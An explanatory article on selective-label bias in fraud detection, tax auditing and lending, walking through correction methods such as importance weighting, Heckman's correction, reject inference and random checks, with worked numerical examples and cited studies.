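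The researchers inferred race from taxpayers' names and where they lived. These give only a probability that someone is Black, so the study reports a range instead of a single figure. Audits are uncommon for both Black and non-Black taxpayers. Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* gives the difference in audit rates from the 2023 version of the study as 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points.

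The study focuses on people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* reports that Black taxpayers make 21% of the claims but receive 43% of the audits of claimants. Black claimants are therefore about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as other claimants.

Elzayn and colleagues trace much of this gap to a policy choice. The IRS prioritizes catching overclaims of *refundable credits*, which it can pay even to people who owe no tax, over other errors. If it audited the same number of claimants but looked for the largest total of underreported tax, a smaller share of the people audited would be Black, and it would find more noncompliance. It would do more audits of business income and fewer about whether a child qualifies as a dependant, but each audit would cost more.

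This result weakens the argument that the IRS audits Black claimants more simply because they underreport more tax. If that were the main reason, searching for underreported tax should not reduce their share of audits. The gap depends on which kind of error the IRS looks for. Because of that choice, the training data for any model built on these audits would also contain many examples of wrongly claimed dependants and relatively few of hidden business income.

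### Higher rates or more checks?

A group may get more checks because it breaks the rules more often, so unequal flagging rates alone don't prove that a model is wrong. Differences in the records can also come from both behaviour and unequal checking. Suppose 15% of people in Eastside and 10% in Westside break the rules, and the office makes 2,000 random checks in Eastside and 500 in Westside. It will find 300 rule-breakers in Eastside and 50 in Westside. That is a sixfold difference, but a factor of four comes from extra checking and only a factor of 1.5 from behaviour.

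The average rate of correct flags per check can differ even between identical groups, as it did when the welfare office checked incomplete paperwork first and stopped sooner in Westside. This limits what defenders of a model can show by citing that rate. In Amsterdam's first model, a larger share of flags were correct for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants. This could mean that the model flagged too few non-Dutch applicants, but the difference alone doesn't establish that.

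To decide where to check next, the office needs to know how likely the next check in each district is to find a rule-breaker. By the end, its checks in Eastside were finding rule-breakers only 5% of the time, while one more check in Westside would have had a 55% chance of finding one. Moving some checks from Eastside to Westside would therefore catch more people, although both districts have the same true rate of rule-breaking.

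Random checks within each group are the most direct way to compare true rates, if the checks are equally thorough. In Rotterdam, some people only had to submit documents, while others had investigators visit their homes and count toothbrushes. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups break the rules. If one group gets home visits that uncover 80% of cases and the other gets document checks that uncover 40%, the recorded rates will be 8% and 4%, even with perfectly random selection. Reviewers must also apply the same standard to both groups, which is difficult with a label as subjective as "investigation-worthy".

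An organisation would need about 1,100 random checks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 20% and 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 10% and 20%, about 200 checks per group would be enough.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the organisation's checks can also help. The Oakland study compared police records with a health survey for this reason, and the experiment with older and younger bank applicants could compare the model's rejections with real fraud outcomes. Tip-offs from neighbours are less dependable because they may reflect whom the neighbours distrust.

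Even if true rates differ between groups, an organisation may not be entitled to act on the difference. Braun and colleagues report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high-risk because of their language. Rotterdam's random sample could at least have shown whether fraud was more common among people with poor Dutch, if it included enough of them. But the reporters never learned which people in the training data came from that sample.

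## Correcting for missing labels by calculation

Many organisations have years of records on selected cases and no practical way to check the others. Several methods try to correct for the missing labels by calculation alone. Each relies on an assumption about either the selection process or the unselected cases.

The tax office from earlier is a convenient test case. It receives 2,000 returns with large expense claims and 8,000 with ordinary ones, and each group contains 400 false returns. The office can choose which returns to audit by lottery, by a fixed cut-off or by auditors' judgement.

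### Weighting the labelled cases

Importance weighting makes each labelled case stand for similar cases that have no label. Each labelled case counts as

weight = 1 / P(*S* = 1 | *X*)

cases, where P(*S* = 1 | *X*) is its selection probability. In the lottery, the office audits half of the large claims and 5% of the ordinary ones, so the weights are 2 and 20. It finds 200 false returns among the large claims and 20 among the ordinary ones. The estimated total is 200 × 2 + 20 × 20 = 800, which is correct.

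If the office never recorded the probabilities, it can train a second model to predict which returns the auditors chose. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this model has no selective labels problem, because the records show whether anyone selected each case.

Weighting requires overlap and labels that are missing at random. When auditors use their own judgement, the same weights reproduce the earlier overestimate of 2,200 false returns. With the cut-off, the weight for ordinary claims is undefined (1 divided by zero), and there are no audited returns to apply it to.

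Small audit probabilities make the estimate unreliable even when they are above zero. If the office audited 1% of ordinary claims, it would make 80 audits and expect to find four false returns, each counting as 100. It could easily find two or six by chance, and the estimate would then be 200 or 600 instead of 400. Chang and Wiens note that sharp rules about which patients to test produce such extreme probabilities.

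Weighting is better at correcting totals than at improving models. If labels are missing at random, the rate among labelled cases of each kind is already correct. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model that estimates probabilities directly, such as logistic regression, then needs no correction. The weights only change which kinds of case the model fits most closely. In the card-fraud test by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, weighting lowered precision.

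### Heckman's two equations

Heckman's correction is meant for selection that depends on unrecorded information. It uses one equation for selection and another for the outcome:

the case is selected if *a* + *u* > 0

outcome = *b* + *e*

Here *a* and *b* depend on recorded features, while *u* and *e* are unrecorded influences. If auditors know things that help them find false returns, *u* and *e* tend to be high together. The average outcome among selected cases is then

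*b* + *c* × λ

where *c* measures how strongly *u* and *e* move together. The quantity λ, called the *inverse Mills ratio*, depends only on the selection probability. If *u* follows the usual bell curve (the normal distribution), λ is 0.80 when the office selects half of the cases and 2.06 when it selects 5%. It is higher for rarely selected cases because they need a stronger unrecorded reason to be chosen.

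The office first estimates each return's selection probability and converts it to λ. It then fits the outcome equation to the audited returns, with λ as an extra feature whose coefficient is *c*.

Suppose two branches of the tax office receive similar returns. The well-staffed branch audits half of them and finds that they understate the tax by €1,300 on average. The short-staffed branch audits only the most suspicious 5% and finds an average of €2,560. The averages differ by €1,260 and the values of λ by 1.26, so *c* is €1,260 / 1.26 = €1,000. Subtracting *c* × λ from either branch's average gives €500, the average understatement for all returns, audited or not.

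This works because staffing affects the chance of an audit but not the tax that people owe. Without a variable like staffing, the method can separate *b* from *c* × λ only through the exact shape of the λ curve. That shape comes from assuming a normal distribution, so the correction is wrong if the assumption is wrong.

If a model makes every decision by applying a strict threshold to recorded features, there is no unrecorded influence on selection for the method to correct. The problem is instead that labeled and unlabeled cases don't overlap, so the outcome equation can only extrapolate to the unlabeled ones.

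In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, Heckman's method performed poorly when a lender followed its model on every application. They attribute this to the close correlation between selection and outcome when the lender's model is accurate. Heckman's method outperformed their own only when staff overrode more than 20% of decisions using a feature missing from the data.

### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

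Reject inference estimates an outcome for each refused applicant and then trains a model on all applicants, accepted and refused. The crudest version labels every refused applicant as a defaulter. Another version, *extrapolation*, trains a model on the accepted applicants, uses it to score the refused ones, and labels those above a certain risk as defaulters.

With *parcelling*, a lender assumes that refused applicants are riskier than accepted ones with similar scores. If 10% of accepted applicants in a score band defaulted, the lender might assume that 15% of the refused ones would have. It would then label a random 15% of the refused applicants in that band as defaulters.

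Extrapolation is circular. In the earlier loan officer example, 5% of the accepted applicants defaulted and 20% of the refused ones would have. A model trained on the accepted loans predicts 5% for everyone, and retraining it with that prediction as the refused applicants' label leaves the estimate at 5%. Parcelling would give the right answer if the lender assumed that refused applicants default four times as often as accepted ones, but the lender can't tell from its records whether the right multiple is two, four or ten.

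Hand and Henley reviewed these methods in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) and argued that they were unlikely, in principle, to improve a model. Crook and Banasik later tested some of them and concluded that extrapolation was useless. They also found that any gains from reweighting were smaller for lenders that accepted more applicants, which makes sense because those lenders have fewer missing labels.

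Most later studies tested their methods on accepted applicants, which cannot show whether a method works for the refused ones. Kozodoi and colleagues had better data from Monedo, an online lender. Its records of small loans in Spain covered 39,579 accepted applications and 18,047 refused ones. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. The borrower fell at least three months behind on 39% of the ordinary accepted loans and 66% of the random ones.

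The researchers trained models on the accepted applications, with or without a correction, and tested them on the random loans. They calculated the share of bad loans among the applicants each model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%:

| Training method | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all refused applicants as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
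| Bivariate probit (Heckman's approach for yes-or-no outcomes) | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Heckman's two steps, with a more flexible outcome model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Extrapolation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Importance weighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the established methods made little difference, and two made the model much worse. Bias-aware self-learning, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed themselves, did better. It discards the refused applicants who are most unlike the accepted ones, because any guess about them would be unreliable, and those who are most similar, because they would add little. A simple model then labels only the remaining applicants for whom its predictions are most confident, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. The process repeats until the estimated performance stops improving.

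For every 1,000 loans, this method would accept about 18 fewer bad ones than a model that ignored refused applicants. The gain is useful for a lender but modest, as the researchers say. Most of it came from discarding the applicants for whom labels were most lacking instead of guessing their labels. The result comes from a single lender, where three of the five researchers had worked.

The researchers had more success estimating a model's performance. Their procedure gives each refused applicant a random outcome, using the risk score from a past model as the probability of default. It calculates the performance measure, repeats this with new random outcomes and averages the results. On Monedo's data, its estimates of AUC were typically off by 0.01, compared with 0.12 when the researchers tested models only on accepted applicants.

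The earlier warning against using a model's own scores to count the bad cases it missed applies to blind spots, where the scores themselves are wrong. The insurer's model expected 2% fraud in group B, so using its scores to fill in the missing labels would have produced 2% fraud there and appeared to confirm the mistake. The lender's scores were at least roughly right in treating refused applicants as riskier.

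### Pseudo-labels that improve in rounds

A *pseudo-label* is a model's estimate that serves as the label of an unlabelled case. The method that Chang and Wiens propose revises these estimates repeatedly, following a general procedure called *expectation-maximization*. It is meant for hospitals that test some groups less than others and record untested patients as healthy:

1. Train one model on tested patients to predict illness, and another on all patients to predict who gets a test.
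2. Keep the real results of tested patients. Give each untested patient the first model's prediction as a pseudo-label, such as 0.2 for a 20% chance of illness.
3. Retrain the illness model on everyone, with an extra penalty described below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions stop changing.

The penalty compares the recorded label with the predicted chance of illness multiplied by the chance of a test. An untested patient's recorded label is 0, so the penalty lowers the prediction, especially for patients who were likely to be tested. With a pseudo-label of 0.2, the prediction that minimises the training error is 0.17 if the chance of a test was 90%, 0.19 if it was 30% and 0.2 if it was zero.

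The penalty offsets some of the effect of unequal testing. If doctors test men more often than women with the same symptoms, it lowers predictions more for the men. But it shifts predictions deliberately, without adding new evidence about any patient. The method relies on the assumptions that group membership affects testing but not illness among patients with the same recorded features, and that doctors don't act on unrecorded signs of illness. If women really are ill less often than men with the same recorded features, the method treats a real difference as an error.

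Chang and Wiens report that the method reduced differences between groups in simulations and in a partly simulated sepsis task, without making the model worse at ranking patients. They acknowledge that it can't provide any information about patients who had no chance of being tested. Pseudo-labels for those patients are still extrapolated from tested patients.

Extrapolation can still be accurate. In some of the lending simulations by Valdrighi and colleagues, this method predicted repayment about as well as a model trained on every outcome, even though the lender refused everyone below a threshold. Those simulations describe applicants by credit score and race, and the chance of repayment follows the score fairly closely. A new type of fraud may have no such connection to the cases reviewers have already seen.

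### Agreement among experts as a label

If experts never investigate a certain kind of case, they may be right that it is harmless. De-Arteaga and colleagues applied this idea to the child-protection hotline. They trained a model to predict which reports call workers would investigate. If the predicted chance was below 5%, they trusted the workers' judgement and added the report to the training data as a case in which the authorities would not remove the child. They then used importance weighting to correct for the remaining selection.

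The rule complements weighting by supplying labels for reports with almost no chance of investigation, which weighting can't handle.

The researchers tried the rule on the first report about each of 47,305 children. It made no difference to overall performance on the real data, probably because call workers confidently dismissed very few reports. In the partly artificial version, the rule greatly improved the model's predictions for dismissed reports. But the researchers had made those reports low-risk by design, and so had assumed that the experts were right.

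The same idea can cover outcomes that a single label captures badly. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out that a child may be at risk without needing to leave home. They train a model on call workers' decisions where the workers seem to agree, and on observed outcomes elsewhere.

Usually only one worker handles a report, so agreement between workers has to be inferred. The method trains a model to predict the workers' decisions and estimates how much each worker's past decisions influenced each prediction. A confident prediction suggests agreement if it draws on many workers' decisions, but if it draws mostly on one worker's, it may only reflect that person's habits. In tests, the combined model was more precise at identifying a group of children whom workers considered at high risk but whose risk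 the usual outcome label did not fully capture.

The method fails if the experts share a mistake. If every tax auditor believed that people with ordinary claims are honest, the rule would label all 8,000 of those returns "honest", including the 400 false ones, and the model would learn to repeat the error with high confidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that agreement can come from shared biases and that observed data alone can't rule this out. They suggest comparing the experts' agreed decisions across groups, but a difference doesn't prove bias, and experts who treat all groups equally could still be wrong.

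The method is especially unsuitable when a flagging model selects the cases. It would treat the consistency of a fixed threshold as expertise and label every unflagged case "genuine", which is the same as using default labels.

### What differences between reviewers can reveal

Disagreement between reviewers can be more informative than agreement. Contraction uses differences between strict and lenient reviewers to evaluate a model, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) uses them to train a model.

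They treat the choice of reviewer as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects who gets a label but has no other connection with the outcome. The staffing of the tax office's branches played the same role in the Heckman example. If *Z* identifies the reviewer, their formula for cases with the same recorded features is

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) = Cov(*S* × *Y*, *Z* | *X*) / Cov(*S*, *Z* | *X*)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together. If there are only two reviewers and both receive the same number of cases, the formula reduces to the difference in how many bad cases they find divided by the difference in how many cases they check.

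Suppose Ben and Ann each receive 100 similar returns at random, and 20 in each batch are false. Both use unrecorded information to choose which returns to check. Ben checks 40 and finds 12 false ones, while Ann checks 60 and finds 16. Their success rates, 30% and 27%, are both higher than the true rate of 20%. But Ann's 20 extra checks found four more false returns, which gives the true rate of 20%.

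The formula gives the correct answer here because Ann is 20 percentage points more likely than Ben to check any return, whether it is false or honest. If Ben had already picked the most suspicious returns, Ann's extra 20 checks might have found only two more false returns, and the formula would have given 10%. In general, the formula works only if unrecorded information doesn't make the gap between reviewers' checking rates larger or smaller for riskier cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may often be too strong.

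Without it, the reviewers' results still limit the possible rate. Ben found 12 false returns and left 60 unchecked, so between 12% and 72% of his batch is false. For Ann, the range is 16% to 56%. Because the batches are similar, both ranges apply to returns of this kind, so the true rate must lie between 16% and 56%. A third reviewer who checked 95 returns and found 19 false ones would narrow the range to between 19% and 24%.

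A model can train on such a range even if it includes 50%. The method chooses the answer with the smaller possible loss. The range from 16% to 56% extends 34 points below 50% but only six above it, so the model learns to treat these returns as honest. They get less weight than they would if the whole range were below 50%.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers who differed in leniency and hid the outcomes of the loans these officers would have refused. The version that uses ranges predicted better than models trained only on the remaining outcomes, especially when unrecorded information influenced the officers more. It even did better than the exact formula in simulations where the formula's condition held. Chen and colleagues suggest that the formula did worse because it divides by an estimated covariance, which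 makes it unstable when reviewers differ little.

Both versions, like contraction, need reviewers who receive similar cases and choose for themselves which to check. The comparison would fail if Ann handled only builders' returns and Ben only restaurants'.

### Retraining for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues build on the work with ranges by applying it to a lender that retrains its model repeatedly. For each refused applicant, the lender assumes only that the chance of repayment lies between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. The expected training error would be different at each limit, and the lender trains on a smooth approximation to the larger one:

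worst-case error = log(exp(error at *l*) + exp(error at *u*))

Accepted applicants keep their real outcomes. If the lender knows nothing about a refused applicant, the limits are 0% and 100%, and this formula pulls the estimate towards 50%.

In the example of the lender whose customers would all repay, that is enough to stop the estimates from becoming more extreme without any evidence. They would settle at about 53% for homeowners and 47% for tenants, instead of moving to 99% and 1%. The lender would still refuse every tenant, because 47% is below its threshold.

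To narrow the limits, the lender can assume that similar applicants have similar chances of repayment. Suppose the chance changes by at most one percentage point for each point of credit score, and that 80% of accepted applicants with a score of 600 repay. The repayment rate for refused applicants with a score of 580 must then be between 60% and 100%. For those with a score of 500, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Each new round of accepted applicants can narrow these ranges but cannot widen them.

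Valdrighi and colleagues prove that one round of worst-case retraining can't produce a model too far from the one that complete labels would have produced. For logistic regression, the distance is at most

(*R* / γ) × average width of the ranges

where *R* is the largest possible size of an applicant's features and γ measures the curvature of the training error, as before. The average includes accepted applicants, whose width is zero. If the lender refuses 40% of applicants and the ranges for them are ten percentage points wide, the average width is 0.04. If it refuses 90% and knows nothing about them, the average is 0.9 and the guarantee is more than 20 times weaker.

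After many rounds, the distance from the stable model is at most κ / (1 − η), where κ is the largest possible distance after one round and η is the factor by which retraining with complete labels shrinks the distance each round. If η is one half, this bound is twice κ. The theorem requires η to be below 1, and it proves that the model stays within this distance but not that it converges.

In their lending simulation, the worst-case method came closer to the stable model than any other method they tested, and it predicted about as well as a model with complete labels. By the end, the average range for refused applicants was only 16% to 24%. A *doubly robust* method, which combines weighting with a model's predictions, became very inaccurate, possibly because the lender's strict threshold left no overlap.

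These results assume that the lender knows the limit on how quickly the chance of repayment can change between applicants. In the simulation, setting this limit 50% too high or too low did little harm. The lower limit brought the model closer to the stable one because it produced narrower ranges. However, those ranges might exclude the true values, which would invalidate the guarantee.

The lender can't work out the limit from accepted applicants alone, because repayment might change more sharply among those it refuses. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest asking experts or accepting some applicants at random. Their estimate from 2,000 random acceptances was nearly twice the true value, but it led to predictions almost as good as the true value did.

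### Why some assumption is always necessary

The fixed cut-off is the hardest test for all these methods. The tax office audits every large claim and no ordinary ones, and each method handles the ordinary claims differently:

| Method | Main assumption | Result for ordinary claims |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Labels are missing at random and there is overlap | None, because the weight is undefined |
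| Heckman's correction | Unrecorded influences follow a normal distribution, and something affects selection but not the outcome | An extrapolation of the outcome equation |
| Reject inference | Unselected cases resemble selected ones, or differ from them by a known amount | The first model's guess, perhaps adjusted |
| Pseudo-labels | Labels are missing at random, and group membership affects only who gets checked | The first model's guess |
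| Expert agreement | Experts are right wherever they agree | All honest |
| Differing reviewers | Reviewers receive similar cases and choose differently | Anything from 0% to 100% false, because every reviewer follows the cut-off |
| Worst-case retraining | Risk changes only gradually between similar cases | A range that depends on the assumed limit |

In the earlier example, audits found false returns among 25% of claims of around €60,000 and 15% of claims of around €40,000. Those results were consistent with a rate of either 5% or 40% for claims of around €20,000, so any calculation that uses only those records must give the same answer whichever rate is true. A single figure will be wrong in at least one case, and a range that covers both rates may be too wide to help the office decide what to audit.

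Assuming a limit on how fast the rate changes with claim size can narrow the range. If the rate changes by at most half a percentage point for every €1,000 claimed, the rate at €20,000 must be between 5% and 25%, which excludes 40%. If it can change by up to 1.25 points, the range is 0% to 40%. The audits of larger claims are consistent with both limits. A tax expert may have good reasons to prefer one of them, such as knowing how people with modest claims hide cash income, but that knowledge has to come from outside the audit records.

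## Checking some cases at random

The tax office that audited only large claims could not tell from its records whether 5% or 40% of claims of around €20,000 were false. It could find out by auditing 20 of those claims at random. It should find about one false claim if the rate is 5%, and about eight if the rate is 40%. If it concluded that the rate was 40% when it found four or more false claims, and 5% otherwise, it would be wrong about 2% of the time, whichever rate was true.

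A *random check* is a review, or a reversal of a block, that an organisation chooses at random with a known probability. Most calculations have to assume overlap and labels that are missing at random. Random checks guarantee both, because any case can be drawn and the auditors' suspicions don't affect the draw. This holds only if someone checks every case drawn. If auditors skip the ones that look honest, their unrecorded information again affects which cases get labels.

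### Estimating how many cases the model missed

Earlier, an organisation reviewed the 1,000 highest-scoring of 100,000 cases and confirmed 300 as bad, so its recall could have been anything from 0.3% to 100%. Suppose it now checks 1,000 of the other 99,000 cases at random and finds five bad ones. That 0.5% rate implies about 495 missed cases and a recall of 300 in 795, or about 38%.

Five is a small number, so the estimate is rough. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for recall, along with the results for two other outcomes:

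| Random checks | Bad cases found | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 45% to 100% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 495 | 38% | 21% to 65% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 495 | 38% | 32% to 45% |

The first row shows that when managers find no bad cases in a random sample, the model could still be missing more than half of all bad cases. The interval in the second row is wide but still useful, because it rules out both a model that catches nearly everything and one that catches almost nothing.

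Nearly all the cases in a random sample are good, so even a low rate of wrong verdicts also distorts the recall estimate. If reviewers wrongly label just 0.5% of good cases as bad, recall will appear to be 23% instead of 38%. The organisation should therefore check every "bad" verdict independently.

The organisation can check some groups of cases at a higher rate than others, as long as it records each case's probability of being checked. Suppose that 400 of the 495 missed cases are among the 9,000 that scored just below the threshold, and 95 are among the remaining 90,000. If reviewers check 500 from each group, each bad case they find counts as 18 in the first group and 180 in the second. They would find about 23 bad cases, compared with five if they spread the same 1,000 checks evenly, and the typical error in the estimated number missed would fall from about 220 to 155.

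Discovering a rare kind of case takes many more checks. If a share *p* of cases belongs to that kind, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a kind of case makes up one in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. A model would learn very little from a single example, and collecting 30 would take about 30,000 checks. Large blind spots are much easier to find. The frauds the insurer overlooked in group B made up 3% of all claims, so 99 random reviews would have had a 95% chance of including at least one.

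### Random tax audits and samples of posts

The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of tax returns under its National Research Program. It uses the results to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. The agency's ordinary audits can't provide this figure because they concentrate on returns that already look wrong.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2023) tested whether one set of audits could both recover money and estimate the tax gap. The method gives returns with larger predicted errors a higher chance of an audit, but gives every return some chance, and then weights the results to correct for the unequal chances. In tests on IRS data, it recovered about as much money as methods designed only to maximize revenue, and it gave an unbiased estimate of the tax gap across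 all taxpayers.

Meta and YouTube use random samples to estimate how often users see posts or videos that break the rules. Reviewers label a sample of views, including views of content that no model flagged and no user reported. If 17 of 10,000 sampled views broke the rules, the estimated rate would be 0.17%, with a 95% interval of 0.10% to 0.27%. Sampling views instead of posts gives most weight to content that many people see, so it is a poor way to find a threatening post that gets only 50 views in a small closed group.

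### Tasting apples that look bad

Random checks take up time that reviewers could spend on suspicious cases. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied this trade-off as the *apple tasting* problem in work published in 1992 and 2000. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes the original example, in which a learner in a packaging plant looks at apples one by one and decides which to taste. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one, but the learner can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. For a review team, tasting an apple corresponds to opening a case, and the good apples are the frauds.

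Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the main result. Suppose a method that learns the truth about every apple would taste at most *M*₊ rotten apples and discard at most *M*₋ good ones. If only tasting reveals the truth, a randomised version of the method makes on average at most

*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋)

mistakes over *T* apples.

A simple argument explains the square root. Suppose that, with probability *p*, the learner tastes each apple it would otherwise discard. It then wastes at most about *p* × *T* tastings and discards about 1/*p* good apples for each one it discovers, or *M*₋/*p* in total. The sum of these two numbers is lowest when *p* = √(*M*₋/*T*), where it equals 2√(*T* × *M*₋).

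With 10,000 apples and an *M*₋ of four, the best probability is 2%, and the two sources of extra mistakes add about 200 each, or 4% of all apples in total. With a million apples, the best probability is 0.2%, and they add about 2,000 each, or 0.4% in total. An organisation that handles more cases can therefore learn the same thing by exploring a smaller share of them.

The formula assumes that one of the learner's candidate rules classifies every apple correctly. Raman and colleagues extend the theory to cases where none does. In those cases, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule also grows roughly with the square root of *T*.

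They also show why rare targets are difficult. If only one kind of apple in an endless variety is good, the learner has to keep tasting apples that look bad to find it. The task is easier when only one kind is bad, because the learner can taste everything and find it after a single mistake. Looking for a new type of fraud among mostly honest payments is more like looking for the one good kind of apple.

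According to *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020), STAP, an algorithm by Helmbold and colleagues, randomly tastes some apples that it predicts are not worth tasting. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that a learner can also succeed without randomness whenever the task is learnable with full information. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a version in which the learner also chooses which apple to consider next, much as a reviewer chooses from a queue.

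### Accepting some applicants below the cut-off

The same trade-off applies to lending, where accepting an applicant corresponds to tasting an apple. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulates a new bank that makes a profit if at least 70% of its loans are repaid. The bank first accepts everyone above a certain credit score. It then trains a model on their repayments and accepts anyone whose estimated chance of repayment is above 70%.

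When the first cut-off was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the resulting decisions were essentially useless. Each simulation sampled 10,000 applicants to rule out a shortage of data as the cause. More lenient cut-offs sometimes led to nearly ideal decisions, but a bank can't know in advance which cut-off is lenient enough.

Repeated retraining may not help. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that some training algorithms change a model's decisions only when the model makes errors on its training data. If the model is right about everyone the bank accepted, such an algorithm leaves its decisions unchanged, including its refusals. They prove that, in that case, a bank that starts out too strict stays too strict.

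Tossing a coin for every applicant would solve the problem, but Kilbertus and colleagues consider it too costly for lenders, and unethical when the decision is whether to release a defendant. They prove that a bank needs only to give every kind of applicant a chance of acceptance above zero, then weight each result by 1 divided by that chance. The bank can still accept everyone it expects to repay and choose at random only among the others. It could even accept every hundredth applicant below the cut-off, although applicants who discovered this schedule could exploit it.

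Exploring is cheapest near the cut-off. Suppose the bank gains 0.3 units when a borrower repays and loses 0.7 when one defaults. A loan to someone with a 65% chance of repaying loses 0.05 units on average, while a loan to someone with a 30% chance loses 0.4, eight times as much.

A bank can also limit the share of accepted applicants who default, as Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024) propose in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*. They object to earlier schemes that accept everyone at first, because few banks would tolerate such losses even for a year. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the bank accepts 900 applicants in the usual way, of whom 5% default. It can then accept another 50 from groups it knows little about. Even if all 50 default, there will be 95 defaults among 950 loans, exactly 10%. In tests on two public datasets, the method accepted more of the people who deserved acceptance,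 though overall performance fell slightly.

### How Stripe let some blocked payments through

Stripe randomly reversed some of its fraud model's decisions on real payments. Michael Manapat, who worked there, explained the method in a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, and in a more detailed talk of the same name that InfoQ published in 2018. A model that blocks most fraud leaves few examples of it for training the next model. If it blocks some types of fraud better than others, the next model learns mainly about the types that got through.

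In the later talk, Manapat starts with a simple policy. The system blocks payments that score above 50, but lets a random 5% of them through and waits to see whether the cardholder disputes them. He illustrates this with invented figures for a million payments:

| Score | Payments | Payments with a known outcome | Known frauds | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
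| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Of the 5,000 payments let through, 4,000 were fraudulent, so precision is 80%. Each payment let through represents 20 that scored above 50, so 80,000 of the payments scoring above 50 were fraudulent. Recall is 80,000 out of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. When Stripe trained a new model, it gave the same weight of 20 to each payment let through and left out the ones it had blocked.

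The recall figure depends on disputes to reveal the 10,000 frauds that scored below 50. Finding frauds that both the model and the cardholder missed would require random checks of payments the model approved.

The policy is also expensive, since 4,000 frauds at €76 each, the average in the EBA's figures, would cost about €300,000. Manapat therefore recommends letting the chance of a reversal fall as the score rises. A payment that scores 51 could easily be genuine, but one that scores 100 almost certainly isn't, so the system might let through only one in 1,000 or 10,000 payments that score 100. He suggests setting a budget for the fraud, such as $10,000 a month, and spending most of it where the model is least certain.

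The weight is still 1 divided by the chance of going through, but it now differs between payments. In another of Manapat's examples, the system let four payments through:

| Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Genuine |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraudulent |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | Genuine |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraudulent |

The payments above 50 have a total weight of nine, and fraud accounts for five of that, so precision is 56%. The total weight of all fraud is six, so recall is five in six, or 83%. The same four payments show how other thresholds would perform. Blocking everything above 62 would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 83%. Blocking everything above 40 would give 60% precision and 100% recall. A company can compare any number of thresholds or new models this way without running a new experiment for each.

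Large weights make the estimates unstable, however, as Stripe found when it first tracked precision and recall over the previous 90 days. If the system lets through one in 10,000 payments with a score of 100, each payment it lets through has a weight of 10,000, and the estimates change sharply whenever such a payment enters or leaves the 90-day period. Manapat also warns that payments are not independent, because a fraudster whose card fails will often try it again. He suggests allowing or blocking a customer's whole checkout session.

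These talks describe Stripe's methods in 2015 and 2018, which may have changed since. There is little more recent evidence on how common such checks are, apart from the unquantified claim by Shuster and colleagues and the loans that Monedo approved at random.

### Drawing insurance claims in proportion to suspicion

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) applies the idea to insurers. Insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted risk. The paper compares this practice with drawing claims at random, in proportion to their predicted risk. Suppose an insurer is picking one claim to investigate from ten, where one has a predicted risk of 60% and the other nine have 10% each. The usual practice always picks the riskiest claim, while the randomised rule picks it 40% of the time.

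In the simulation, two characteristics of a claim, each measured from 0 to 1, affect the probability of fraud. The true weight of each is 1, but the insurer's initial best guess is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Under the usual practice, the insurer always picks a claim that scores 1 on both characteristics. The outcomes of such claims depend only on the sum of the two weights, so the insurer can learn that the sum is 2, but not whether the weights are 1 and 1 or, say, 1.5 and 0.5.

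Revelas and colleagues ran each rule 50 times, with 1,000 investigations per run. The estimates settled on the wrong weights under the usual practice and the right ones under the randomised rule. A model with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would estimate the risk of a claim with only the first characteristic at 82% instead of the true 73%, and would rank it above an equally risky claim with only the second.

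The paper doesn't report how much fraud the randomised rule leaves undetected, but a rough estimate is possible from its set-up. Of the claims that the usual practice picks, 88% are fraudulent. The randomised rule mostly picks claims with middling values, about 73% of which are fraudulent. The insurer therefore detects about 150 fewer frauds per 1,000 investigations in order to learn the right weights.

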